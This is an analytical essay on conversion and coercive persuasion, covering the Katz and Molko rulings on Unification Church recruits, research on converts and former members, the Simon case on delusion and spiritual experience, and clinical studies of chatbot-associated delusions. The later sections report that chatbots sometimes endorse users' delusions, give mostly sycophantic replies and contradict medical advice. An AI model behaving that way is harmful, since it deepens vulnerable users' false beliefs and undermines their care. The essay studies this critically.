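The converts appealed at once. On 28 March, four days after the judge's decision, the appeal court barred the parents from using anybody to change their children's beliefs while the case continued. By 11 April, Underwood, Leslie Brown and Jacqueline Katz had dropped their lawyers and their challenge. The lawyers said they couldn't find out whether Underwood had withdrawn freely. The judges dismissed the three women's petitions and ruled on the other two, from John Hovard and Jan Kaplan.

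The judges overturned both conservatorships. They said that because the orders took away a person's liberty, the law had to be as precise as a criminal statute, and that this one was far too vague. A court can measure whether someone has lost money to a swindler, but advertisers and salesmen try to influence everyone all the time, and there is no agreed truth against which a judge could measure deceit in religion. The judges also held that the law had never authorised such orders, even if the evidence was read as favourably to the parents as possible, and that the orders violated the converts' religious freedom. A court that asked whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed someone's life would arguably be investigating whether the faith was valid.

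To override an adult believer, someone would have to show that the person was gravely disabled, which California's mental health law defined as being "unable to provide for his basic personal needs for food, clothing or shelter". A mental disability caused by brainwashing and needing treatment would have to be proved under that law, with its safeguards for involuntary treatment. The judges wrote that anything less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

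The judges accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the parents' experts, and that the experts' testimony, if believed, supported the claim of coercive persuasion. Under their standard, a judge asks only whether the convert can eat, dress and find somewhere to live, and doesn't need to settle that dispute or decide whether Moon is the Messiah. But a convert who can do all of this may still have lost a career, most of their friends and much of their curiosity. The judges acknowledged that religious freedom has drawbacks, quoting Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1944 that it requires people to put up with "a good deal of rubbish".

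The three women who changed their minds complicate both sides' arguments. Brown had once left the church, thought about it for four days and gone back, which looks like a considered endorsement. Weeks after the hearing, she accepted the conservatorship she had opposed. The parents could say that she was thinking for herself again, while the church could say that her parents had pressured her, as they accused the church of doing. Her approval at either time tells us little unless we know what happened to her in between.

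The judges decided not to pursue complaints that the parents or their helpers had disobeyed the order of 28 March. The three women had presumably gone home, and further proceedings seemed more likely to disrupt their families than to achieve anything useful.

### Former members who sued the church

*Katz* was about parents' control over adult converts, while the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) was about whether former converts could hold their recruiter legally responsible.

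David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, was waiting at a bus stop in San Francisco in January 1979 when two men invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night he agreed to visit their farm at Boonville, a few hours north. Each day followed a tight schedule of exercise, lectures and discussion, and a member of the group went with him wherever he walked, even to the bathroom. He asked to leave more than once, and members told him he could but urged him to stay. No one told him until the twelfth day that he was with the Unification Church. Members said the deception was necessary because people who had heard bad stories about the church wouldn't listen otherwise. He stayed for months and gave the church $6,000. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the last session of the California bar examination, and three days later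 he gave up the church.

Tracy Leal was 19 when a recruiter approached her at a San Francisco bus stop that June. She asked several times whether the group was religious or connected with the Moonies, and after twenty-two days she learned that it was. She also stayed, until deprogrammers abducted her in October.

Molko and Leal both sued the church. To prove fraud in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly misrepresented or concealed something, intending the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff justifiably relied on it and suffered damage. The church conceded for the purposes of argument that its members had lied about who they were, but argued that Molko and Leal had learned the truth before they formally joined, so the lie no longer mattered. The two replied that by then the programme had left them unable to refuse.

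A lower court had ruled for the church. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reports that an appeals judge, J. Anthony Kline, thought no court could examine the church's recruiting without also examining whether its doctrine was authentic. The Supreme Court disagreed. In Katz, relatives wanted to wipe out beliefs that the converts still held, whereas Molko and Leal were suing over what the church had done to them. They accepted that their former faith had been sincere, so no court had to decide whether it was real. If they won, the church could still preach, worship and recruit, but it might have to pay for lying to recruits about who it was.

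The court distinguished a novice who knowingly enters a monastery and accepts strong influence there from someone who undergoes such influence without knowing it. It also considered remedies other than lawsuits. Making brainwashing a crime could send church members to prison, and forced deprogramming would bring back the problems in Katz. Delgado had suggested requiring missionaries to get informed consent before trying to convert anyone, but the court thought this would burden religion more than a lawsuit would.

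The court ruled that Molko and Leal were entitled to a trial on fraud and emotional distress, and that Molko could try to recover his money. It didn't find that the church had brainwashed anybody. It rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment because she had been free to leave and stayed for fear that her family would go to hell, and threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech. In a later case against the Hare Krishna movement, a jury awarded a young woman and her mother $32.5 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, the daughter's claim that the movement had brainwashed her failed on appeal because the 1988 ruling required her to show physical restraint.

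The Molko judgment relied on weak evidence for the dangers of coercive persuasion. To support the claim that it can lead to schizophrenia, self-mutilation and suicide, the court cited the Delgado article that Anthony had criticised. For its effects on families, the court cited the evangelical sociologist's book. The lie alone could support the ruling, but the weak sources matter to anyone who quotes it on the dangers of conversion.

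### What happened to the people who joined

The judges in both cases left open how powerful the church's methods were. Barker, who had access that few outsiders got, recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) that she lived in the church's centres, interviewed randomly chosen members, often for eight hours or more, and followed over a thousand people who agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% didn't join, and most who did left voluntarily within two years, so fewer than 5% of the guests were still members by then. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found similar results in an American study of 104 potential recruits.

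These numbers rule out a technique that works on everyone and can't be undone, but not one that overwhelms a few people. Converting several guests in a hundred to a life of street fundraising and arranged marriage might even seem fairly effective. Boonville's methods may also have been harsher than London's. But a parent whose daughter has just joined would be right to think she will probably leave, even if nobody kidnaps her.

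Barker says that when parents did pay deprogrammers, their children often returned to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. She doesn't say how often this happened, but Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, also found people who had gone back. They interviewed and tested 50 members and former members of various groups, all of whom had contacted them about deprogramming, and found no mental illness in the legal sense.

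In *The "Moonies"*, Galanter and colleagues (1979) gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 Unification Church members. The members' psychological well-being was below the average for people of the same age and sex, but they reported having been significantly more distressed before they converted. A critic could cite the first finding as evidence that membership harmed them, and a member could cite the second as evidence that it helped. However, the second finding depends on memory, and the church encouraged its members to see the outside world as Satan's, which may have made them remember their earlier lives as worse than they were. People may also convert when they are at their lowest and would probably have improved anyway.

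*"Moonies" get married* (Galanter, 1986) reports that, three years after the first study of 305 engaged members, 95% were still active and 85% had married the partners chosen for them. Their well-being was still below that of the general population. This doesn't contradict Barker, who began with people arriving at a workshop, because Galanter began with people who had been engaged for a long time, after many others had left. Langone also notes in *Research on Destructive Cults* that everyone took part in Galanter's first study of engaged members, at a meeting the church had organised, but only 66% returned the later questionnaire. Unhappy members may have been less willing to answer.

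For *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), Galanter studied 66 people who had left the church. Roughly a third reported serious emotional problems after leaving, but they appeared to have settled down after an average of 3.8 years. Most still felt considerable loyalty to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed were more negative, and had themselves coerced other members to leave.

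Lewis (1986), in *Reconstructing the "Cult" Experience*, examined that difference in a survey of 154 former members of controversial religious movements. The more contact people had had with the anti-cult movement, the more likely they were to describe their old group in that movement's terms. Trudy Solomon had found the same in an earlier study of former Unification Church members. Both researchers took this as a sign that the anti-cult movement had taught former members how to interpret their experiences.

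The causation could also run the other way, since people with bad memories have more reason to look for an anti-cult group than people with good ones. That explanation works less well for people whose parents had them deprogrammed, because they didn't choose the contact, though parents may have been quicker to pay for deprogramming when things looked worst. In *Sects & Stats*, Lewis adds that former members of two other groups, for which he had less data, were generally positive, so leaving a group doesn't seem to be enough to make people hostile to it.

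This matters for Molko and Leal, who both sued after deprogramming. Their accounts of their state of mind at Boonville might have been different if they had drifted away on their own. But the lies at the bus stops don't depend on how anyone later felt, and the church conceded them for the purposes of argument.

### A chatbot instead of a church

Under the standard in Katz, Anne would have no case, because Ruth can feed, clothe and house herself. It doesn't matter that a chatbot persuaded her rather than a preacher, because the judges were protecting the believer's freedom. If Ruth stopped eating because she thought the universal consciousness would nourish her, a court could ask whether she was able to look after herself, and it wouldn't have to decide whether such a consciousness exists.

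Molko's case is harder to apply to chatbots. His recruiters hid who they were, but Ruth always knew she was typing to a company's software. She may not have known how readily it agreed with people. To sue for fraud on that basis, she would have to show that the company knowingly misled her about it, which would require evidence about the company as well as the model's replies. She would also have to claim she had been harmed. Allan Brooks, who regrets his three weeks of extraordinary beliefs, can claim that in his lawsuit against OpenAI, but Ruth is content and has nothing to sue over. The ruling in Molko gives a remedy to people who have changed their minds again. Ruth hasn't, and the ruling doesn't let her sister Anne sue on her behalf.

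Delgado's idea of informed consent may suit chatbots better than it suited churches. A company could warn users that its model tends to agree with them and that long conversations about religion may change what they believe. The California judges worried about burdening religion. That objection is weaker when the speaker is a software company, though the company might have free-speech objections of its own. People could easily start clicking past the warning, but it would have given Ruth some of the knowledge that the novice has on entering a monastery.

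Ruth also has no group to leave. Nobody escorted her to the bathroom or kept her awake with lectures, so her case lacks much of what the parents' experts called coercive. But it also lacks some of the things that could lead a recruit to leave. A recruit at a workshop could meet a bored or sceptical guest, or notice that members kept disappearing. Ruth might have nobody like that in her evenings. No one can record the day she left, and her use of the app wouldn't show whether she still believed. She could delete it and keep her belief, or use it every night for recipes long after she had stopped believing.

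That makes a study like Barker's difficult to repeat. She needed a starting point, which was the workshop, and a membership she could count. It took her about two years to get access on her own terms, including a list of British members from which to draw a random sample. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be the company's records of who had talked to it about God. A researcher would have to ask those people two years later what they believed, and would depend on the company's cooperation, as Barker depended on the church's.

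Like the parents of 1977, families mostly see effects. Each parent in Katz signed a declaration describing abrupt personality changes and money going to the church, and inferred mind control from them. Anne infers the chatbot's influence from Ruth's absence from lunch. But Anne can see Ruth alone, while Molko's parents, who flew in from Florida, saw him for only a few hours in a week, always with church members present. Barker found that an outsider who understood something of both sides could often get parents and children talking again. A friend of both sisters might do the same without first establishing how Ruth came to change her mind.

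The biggest difference from Boonville is that a complete transcript may exist. The California courts had to reconstruct months of persuasion from memory, expert opinion and drawings. A judge could use Ruth's log to check whether the chatbot claimed to be something it wasn't or urged her to avoid her sister, and how it responded to her doubts. But the judge couldn't determine from the log whether faith or persuasion had changed her, because her faith could be her own even if the log contained every word of the persuasion.

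If Ruth sued the company, she would be choosing to let a court examine her conversations. If Anne asked for a conservatorship, the court might have to take them from Ruth against her will, and strangers would read what she had typed at eleven at night about guilt to decide whether she had meant it.

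## When a clinician should call a belief an illness: the case of Simon

If Anne asked a court for power over her sister, a judge could refuse to consider whether all living things share a consciousness, but would still want to know whether Ruth was ill. A psychiatrist examining Ruth would have to consider the belief, because a strange belief is sometimes the main symptom of an illness. Psychiatrists and philosophers have argued for almost thirty years about Simon, whose beliefs were much stranger than Ruth's and whose life went very well.

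### Messages in candle wax

*Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology* (1997), by the psychologist Mike Jackson and the psychiatrist and philosopher Bill Fulford, describes a man under the pseudonym Simon, with his biography disguised. Jackson had collected Simon's story while studying spiritual experience at a research centre in Oxford. Simon was a black American lawyer from a middle-class Baptist family. He had had a few minor psychic experiences and sometimes consulted a seer about big decisions.

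About four years before his first interview, a group of colleagues threatened to sue Simon for malpractice. He said he was innocent, but fighting the case would be expensive and risky. He set up a small altar in his front room and prayed there before his father's Bible. After an emotional evening, he found that candle wax had run onto the pages and marked certain words and letters. The words and letters had no obvious meaning, but Simon took the marks, which he called seals or suns, as a direct message from God that he had a special mission.

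*Simon's Story* (Fulford, 2022), a teaching version of the case, describes revelations that went on for about 18 months. Simon saw the bull, the 24 elders and the ark of the covenant in the wax. He carried photographs of the marks, but most people were unimpressed by them. He also described thoughts that "short circuit the brain" and bring their own message. He concluded that he was the living son of David and the captain of the guard of Israel. He found this role such a burden that he sometimes asked God why he had been chosen. He said other people's doubts didn't upset him because "I know within myself, what I know".

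Fulford and Radoilska (2012), in *Three Challenges from Delusion for Theories of Autonomy*, report that Simon looked to the seals for guidance, first in deciding to take on his accusers and then in running the case, in which he defended himself. He won, and it emerged that his colleagues had acted from racial motives to damage his growing practice. His reputation rose and he made a lot of money. When the researchers last heard of him, he was setting up a trust fund for research into religious experience.

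Simon had what the Present State Examination, a standard psychiatric interview schedule, calls a primary delusion, in which someone perceives something and is suddenly convinced that it has a special meaning. Under the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD, such a delusion is enough for a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder if it lasts more than a month. For schizophrenia, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM, also requires that the person's work, relationships or self-care have been markedly below their earlier level for much of the time since the symptoms began (Criterion B), but Simon's work had improved.

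Fulford (2011), in *Neuroscience and Values*, infers that under the DSM Simon had a spiritual experience and not schizophrenia. This inference is hasty because the DSM has another diagnosis, delusional disorder, for people with lasting delusions who otherwise function much as before, and Simon might qualify for that. Even if he met the criteria for no illness, that wouldn't show that his belief that God had written to him in wax was true.

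Simon's story also doesn't cover his social life, as Fulford and Radoilska acknowledge, and trouble in that one area would be enough to meet Criterion B. *Epistemic Benefits of Elaborated and Systematized Delusions in Schizophrenia*, which treats Simon as a man whose delusion gave his life meaning, describes his family life as happy, but the account it then quotes doesn't mention this. In Fulford's versions, Simon's family and friends appear only as people to whom the wax meant nothing. An informant could have said whether he still got on well with them.

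### Where Jackson and Fulford draw the line

Jackson and Fulford argue that whether an experience is an illness depends on how it fits into the person's own values and beliefs. Simon's revelations helped him do what he was trying to do, whereas in an illness, similar experiences break down a person's ability to act. Jackson and Fulford reach this view by elimination. The form and content of an experience can't show whether it is an illness, because a mystic and a patient may report the same thing. They don't think that accompanying symptoms, underlying causes or the general description of illness that doctors use for the body can settle it either.

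Wrongly diagnosing an illness and missing one are both serious mistakes. Jackson and Fulford compare giving antipsychotic drugs to someone who has had a spiritual experience with treating political dissidents as if they were ill, as Soviet psychiatrists did. But it would be negligent to leave someone who is ill untreated.

Fulford accepts that this brings values into diagnosis, but argues that they were already there. Criterion B requires a change for the worse, and although the change is a matter of fact, calling it worse is a value judgment. He uses an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare to explain why doctors seldom notice this. "Good strawberry" sounds like a plain description because nearly everyone wants strawberries to be red, sweet and free of grubs, while "good picture" sounds like an opinion because people disagree about pictures. Everyone also wants much the same from a heart,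 but people disagree more about beliefs, desires and motives, as they do about pictures.

A clinician could easily miss this in Ruth's case. She has left her church and seldom sees her sister. A doctor who recorded a decline in Ruth's social functioning would be agreeing with Anne, while Ruth might say that she had stopped spending her Sundays pretending. The number of lunches is a fact, but whether fewer lunches count as a decline depends partly on what Ruth wants from her Sundays.

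### If Simon had lost

A second lawyer could have the same candles, the same conviction and an equally sound defence, but get a less sympathetic judge. If he lost, his practice collapsed and he stopped working, he would seem to meet Criterion B and Simon would not, although the two men were no different on the night of the wax. The diagnosis would then seem to depend on which judge heard the case, when it is supposed to describe the patient.

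This objection can be partly answered, because functioning well is different from succeeding, and good lawyers often lose cases. Before any verdict, a clinician could have asked whether Simon was meeting deadlines, reading documents and telling strong arguments from weak ones. But luck still played some part, because Simon took the seals as encouragement to fight. If he had taken them to mean that God would deal with the lawsuit and he needn't file a defence, the same kind of experience could have ruined him.

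Fulford and Radoilska agree that a good result doesn't prove that a person's agency is intact. They cite Linda Zagzebski's thought experiment about a benign manipulator who secretly watches a woman's reasoning and steps in whenever she is about to believe something false. She ends up with only true beliefs but can't take credit for them. If Simon's success was like this, he was fortunate and may still have been ill.

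So they look for a kind of success that couldn't come from luck, and find problems with every definition they consider. If success means getting what one's society admires, a majority can call dissenters ill. If it means achieving one's own goals, which is closest to Simon's case, the origin of those goals doesn't matter. Someone with adaptive preferences, or with ambitions from a flattering chatbot, could then count as a success. If the goals themselves must be worth having, someone else has to judge whether they are, which brings back the danger of coercion.

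Marek Marzanski and Mark Bratton criticized the criterion on religious grounds. Brett (2002), in *Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology: Dichotomy or Interaction?*, finds their strongest point convincing. People can value a strange experience and do better because of it even if it isn't spiritual, and experiences that religious traditions do accept as spiritual can be crippling. Christian mystics, for example, write of a "dark night of the soul", a period of distress and withdrawal that may come before a renewal. Brett thinks an experience's effect on how a person acts may still matter if someone watches it for long enough, which is reasonable but doesn't help a doctor who has to decide the same day.

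Doctors often treat high blood pressure before it has harmed the patient, because they know what tends to happen to people who have it. Psychiatrists could likewise ask how people with experiences like Simon's usually fare, so that his diagnosis wouldn't depend on the verdict in his court case. But they would need to follow many people who never see a psychiatrist. There seem to be plenty of them, since perhaps 1% to 3% of people outside psychiatric care have delusions as severe as those of patients.

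*Psychopathology AND religious experience?* (Scrutton, 2024) summarises a longer list of signs by Alexander Moreira-Almeida and Adair de Menezes Júnior. They think that in a healthy religious experience, voices are brief and occasional, the person is critical of the experience at first, and the experience fits their background. It causes no lasting suffering or impairment, and it leads to growth and interest in other people rather than isolation. Using several signs makes the diagnosis depend less on a single stroke of luck. Simon would still get a mixed result, since he seems to have grown in confidence but was certain from the first evening. The sign about background also counts against nearly every convert.

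The psychiatrist Roland Littlewood, in *Commentary on "Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology"*, saw no reason why a single case must be either pathological or spiritual, except that clinicians and clergy want order. Mohammed Rashed, also a psychiatrist, argues that only a secular observer has grounds for drawing the distinction, but that explaining it takes tools only a religious observer has. Aftab (2024), in *Two Different "Religious Experience vs Psychopathology" Distinctions*, replies that religious people have always distinguished mystics from the mad, partly by whether the experience is coherent. If Aftab is right, a minister and a psychiatrist could examine Simon and reach different verdicts without either being wrong, because they would be answering different questions.

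### A belief that only a chatbot shares

Fulford and Radoilska quote a dictionary of psychology that defines a delusion as a false belief that the patient's education and culture don't explain, held with complete conviction despite contrary evidence and argument. The DSM's glossary makes a similar exception for beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. Lu, Lukoff and Turner note in *Commentary on "Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology"* that the schizophrenia entry in the DSM's fourth edition included a warning to doctors that seeing the Virgin Mary or hearing God's voice may be a normal part of religious life in some cultures.

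Falsity matters less than the definition suggests. Fulford and Radoilska describe a publican who was certain his wife was unfaithful because she had changed her washing day and the cars in the street were parked differently. His doctors diagnosed a delusion even though they knew she had had an affair. Another man forgot to give his children their pocket money and was convinced this was a terrible sin. He was right that he had forgotten, but his judgment of himself was delusional. A clinician can therefore examine how Ruth arrived at her belief, and how she holds it, without having to settle whether it is true.

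The cultural exception has two good justifications. People who learned a belief from parents, priests or neighbours probably did so in the ordinary way, by trusting others, so the belief is no sign that anything is wrong with them. The exception also discourages doctors from treating unfamiliar religions as diseases.

The first justification could cover some beliefs that people get from chatbots. Trusting a fluent program that hundreds of millions of others consult may be unwise, but it is an ordinary mistake. The justification doesn't cover a belief that the user brought to the conversation and the program only repeated, because the user didn't learn it from someone else, even if it felt that way. A clinician with the chat log could check whether the user or the program introduced the idea.

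A chatbot's agreement is also a poor substitute for a culture's because it depends so much on the product. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) reports that as a conversation lengthens, some models adopt a user's delusional view while others treat it as evidence to evaluate. If a model's agreement were enough for the exception, whether a belief counted as a delusion or a faith could depend on which chatbot the person used, and could change with a software update.

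An online group has a better claim to be a subculture, because it consists of people. The DSM sets no minimum size or age for one, and every religion was once small. But members may have found one another because they already agreed, and if they all got the belief from the same model, their numbers add little support. A clinician might reasonably ask whether members ever disagree, whether they have anything else in common, and what happens to those who leave.

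In the psychiatric condition folie à deux, someone who lives with a deluded person comes to share the delusion. Fulford and Radoilska note that the second person typically holds it only while the two remain in close and largely exclusive contact. Several researchers have compared conversations with chatbots to this condition. The comparison suggests that Ruth could test her belief by not talking to the chatbot for a few weeks and seeing whether the belief fades. If it did, that alone would not show it was a delusion, since a Baptist who stopped going to church and lost touch with her congregation might also find her faith fading.

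If the exception covered only beliefs from the culture a person inherited, it would exclude converts of every kind. Ruth has a Baptist background, but Baptists don't teach her belief in a universal consciousness. Similar ideas are old and widespread, though, particularly in Hindu philosophy, and she could have found them in a library. The exception should also cover cultures that people join. It is harder to apply to Simon, because although his symbols came from the Bible, no church taught that he was captain of the guard of Israel.

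### Converts compared with patients

In 1999 the psychologist Emmanuelle Peters and her colleagues tested how far members of new religious movements resemble psychiatric patients. They compared Hare Krishnas and Druids with psychotic inpatients who had delusions, and with Christian and non-religious control groups. In the main questionnaire, participants marked which unusual beliefs on a list they held, then rated how distressing each one was, how much they thought about it and how convinced they were.

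Members of the new movements scored higher than both control groups on every measure of delusional thinking except distress. They agreed with about as many items as the inpatients and were about as convinced, but they were significantly less distressed and less preoccupied, and showed fewer florid symptoms. It would have been hard to pick out the patients by how many strange beliefs people held or how firmly they held them.

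The difference in distress may partly reflect how the participants were recruited. Distress is one of the things that bring people to hospital, so a study that recruits patients on a ward will tend to find them distressed. The converts were living ordinary lives, and a fellow member who had broken down might not have been there to answer the questions. The results fit the view that distress separates believers from patients, but they also fit the view that distress determines who gets noticed.

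Lim, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) looked for an explanation in *Social relationships and quality of life moderate distress associated with delusional ideation*, comparing 29 members of one new religious movement with 25 people with psychotic disorders and 63 controls. As the title indicates, good relationships and a good quality of life affected how much distress went with such beliefs. This matters for someone who has lost their friends because of a belief, since a chatbot can repeat a creed but can't give practical help such as bringing a meal.

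Contentment isn't a safe test either, because people in hypomania, a state of abnormally raised mood, may be delighted with their delusions. Fulford and Radoilska describe a novice nun who believed that she was Mary Magdalene and was writing a great mystical text. A questionnaire about distress might have missed her illness, but her superiors noticed that she had stopped sleeping, that her behavior was completely out of character and that her poetry was mostly incoherent.

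### What clinicians have found among chatbot users

Here, an *AI-associated delusion* means a delusion that formed or grew during chatbot use, whatever caused it. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a persistent false belief that the person and the chatbot have built up together. That definition assumes an answer to the hardest question, how much the chatbot contributed.

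Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a review by researchers at King's College London of 17 cases from press reports. They later expanded it to 20 cases for publication in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Three themes recurred. People believed that they had discovered the true nature of reality, that the AI was sentient or divine, or that they and the AI were in love. They had clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would suggest a chronic illness such as schizophrenia, though press reports can't replace an examination. A later summary, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), concluded that chatbots seemed to reinforce delusions but that there was no good evidence that they caused new schizophrenia. It adds that nobody knows how common this is.

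Doctors' case reports show more of what else was happening. *You're Not Crazy*, by Pierre and colleagues, describes a woman whose psychosis first appeared during heavy chatbot use. It returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots intensively. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but they attribute the episode itself to drugs. In both cases, a doctor who read only the chat log would have missed important information about medication or drug use.

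Moore and colleagues reviewed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users. According to Augustin and colleagues, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages had delusional content. Conversations tended to continue after the chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. These figures describe conversations that had gone wrong and don't measure how often ordinary ones do.

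*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest clinical study so far. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words connected with AI, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read the notes, which left 73 people.

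| How AI came into the notes | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients in the first row were 0.013% of all the patients. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and brought on new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. In six, the delusion was about the chatbot itself, and one case fitted no category. Most of the 28 had been in psychiatric treatment before, even though 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness.

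The true number of cases is probably higher, because a case could be counted only if the doctor asked about chatbots or the patient mentioned them, and someone wrote it down. The method also couldn't find anyone like Simon, since it excluded everyone without a diagnosis. There was no category for patients whom a chatbot had helped, so a mixed outcome would have been recorded as harm, as neutral use, or not at all.

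OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is over half a million people. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% converges with these figures, but the similarity means little because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and of messages over a much shorter time.

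OpenAI also warns that its detection system flags some people wrongly, which can matter a lot when a condition is rare. Suppose 100 people in a million are ill, and a test catches all of them but also flags one in every thousand healthy people. It will flag about 1,100 people, only 100 of whom are ill. We don't know how accurate OpenAI's system is, so the half-million figure could be far too high. It could also be too low if many people in trouble write nothing that looks alarming.

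Clinicians themselves disagree. For OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists rated whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations were desirable, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this agreement is only moderately good. At Vanderbilt, raters agreed on 86.1% of cases when they sorted patients into the three groups in the table, and on 83.3% when they decided what part the chatbot had played. They were reading other doctors' notes about patients who already had a diagnosis. Neither study measured how often two clinicians who met the same chatbot user would agree that the person was deluded.

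Psychiatrists might well agree about Simon's symptoms. Fulford and Radoilska say that psychiatrists can identify delusions very reliably, and the Present State Examination fits Simon "like a glove". Yet psychiatrists who hear how his story ended disagree about whether he had an unusually benign illness or a religious experience. More training in identifying symptoms wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already recognize the symptoms.

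Some chatbot users may never reach a clinic. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), on assessing chatbot safety, mentions people who report a "spiritual awakening" that clinicians don't recognise as mental illness but that can be profound and destabilising. Its main recommendation is to judge how a conversation develops over time instead of judging single replies, which is close to Brett's advice about mystics.

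### When doctors may overrule a patient

Calling a belief a delusion doesn't by itself give anyone power over the person who holds it. In England, one of the two main routes to that power is the Mental Capacity Act, which lets doctors act in the best interests of someone who is unable to make a particular decision. A delusion can cause that inability, for example if a man is so sure he has a brain tumour that he can't weigh a scan showing that he hasn't.

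The Mental Health Act 1983 works differently, because it can apply to people who have capacity. Two doctors must find that someone has a mental disorder serious enough to warrant detention in hospital, and that detention is justified for their own health or safety or to protect others. If the person is detained for treatment, doctors can give them most psychiatric medication without consent for the first three months. The patient's nearest relative can object to detention for treatment, but a court can set the objection aside. A 2025 Act raises the threshold to a risk of serious harm and lets patients choose who will fill the relative's role, but the government planned to phase in the changes over several years.

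Most American states allow commitment only if a mental illness makes someone dangerous to themselves or others, or gravely disabled. The California judges in *Katz* pointed to this standard, which the state has since widened to cover personal safety and necessary medical care. In many states, doctors also need a finding that a committed patient can't make decisions about medication before they can give it against the patient's will, except in an emergency.

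The Supreme Court limited involuntary commitment in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975). Kenneth Donaldson's father thought his son had delusions and asked a Florida court to commit him, and the state then kept him in hospital for almost fifteen years. The justices held that mental illness alone doesn't justify confining someone who isn't dangerous and can live safely in freedom, on their own or with the help of willing family or friends. Four years later, in *Addington v. Texas*, they required clear and convincing evidence for commitment, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities.

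Two of Fulford and Radoilska's cases show the same principle in England. A bank manager was convinced that he was dying of a brain tumour. His wife, who had seen his depressions begin this way before, brought him to hospital, where doctors detained him because they thought his life was at risk. A labourer believed that he was mentally ill and that mentally ill people get "put away". Doctors thought his life was at risk too, and were ready to detain him, until he accepted their reassurance that nobody would lock him up. They had no doubt that he was deluded, but once the danger had passed they no longer had grounds to hold him.

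The decision was harder with Abeo, a patient of Rashed's whose story Scrutton retells. She was 29, had come to Britain from West Africa, and went to the same Pentecostal church in London as her father. She grew bored with the sermons and turned to a church in her birth country that stressed personal experience of God. Then she stopped working, withdrew from her friends and heard God speak to her. She began to fast. Someone found her confused in a public place, and an ambulance took her to hospital. Doctors detained her because of her symptoms and the risk to herself, and because her father and the London pastor didn't believe her experiences came from God.

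The risk was a proper reason, and the pastor's opinion was a much weaker one. His view could help the doctors decide whether Abeo's beliefs were normal for her religion. But she had left his church for another, so they were asking the pastor of a congregation she had rejected whether her new faith was real. They would have learned more from the church in West Africa. If Ruth were ever in Abeo's position, doctors might make the same mistake by turning to Anne and her minister, the obvious people to ask.

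Abeo resisted treatment and then accepted it. Within weeks she no longer heard God and said that she might have been ill. She had also become, in Rashed's words, "an unmotivated and indifferent young woman". It isn't clear whether the illness, the medication or the loss of her beliefs caused this. Her treatment therefore had mixed results too, and it had helped to change her by the time she said she might have been ill.

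Scrutton, a philosopher and theologian, thinks the doctors may not have had to choose between treating Abeo's illness and respecting her religious experience. She accepts that Abeo was ill and needed help, but argues that an illness can be the occasion for a real religious experience, much as honeysuckle can grow on a broken fence. If so, doctors could have treated the confusion and isolation while someone else helped Abeo keep her sense that her life had a purpose. Scrutton argues as a Christian, but a psychiatrist needn't share her belief that God was involved to see that doctors can treat someone without persuading them that nothing they experienced mattered.

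Nothing in Ruth's life would justify detaining her, but a clinician could still help her, because people can ask for help without being ill. Lu and colleagues point out that in 1994 the DSM added a category called "Religious or Spiritual Problem", which covers distress over losing a faith or converting to a new one and isn't a diagnosis of mental disorder. Under that category, Ruth could talk about missing her sister to someone with no stake in which of them was right about God.

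## Trials that followed people after talking to a chatbot

Ruth drinks less than she did before she started talking to the chatbot, but she might have cut down anyway. Neither she nor Anne nor a clinician can tell, because none of them knows how the same eight months would have gone without it. A randomised trial uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups start out much alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is probably the reason. The result is an average, so Ruth couldn't learn from even a perfect trial what the chatbot did to her.

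### One conversation about a personal problem

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial in July 2025 with 2,302 people chosen to be broadly representative of the country (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each person had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while a control group of about 250 people talked about their hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

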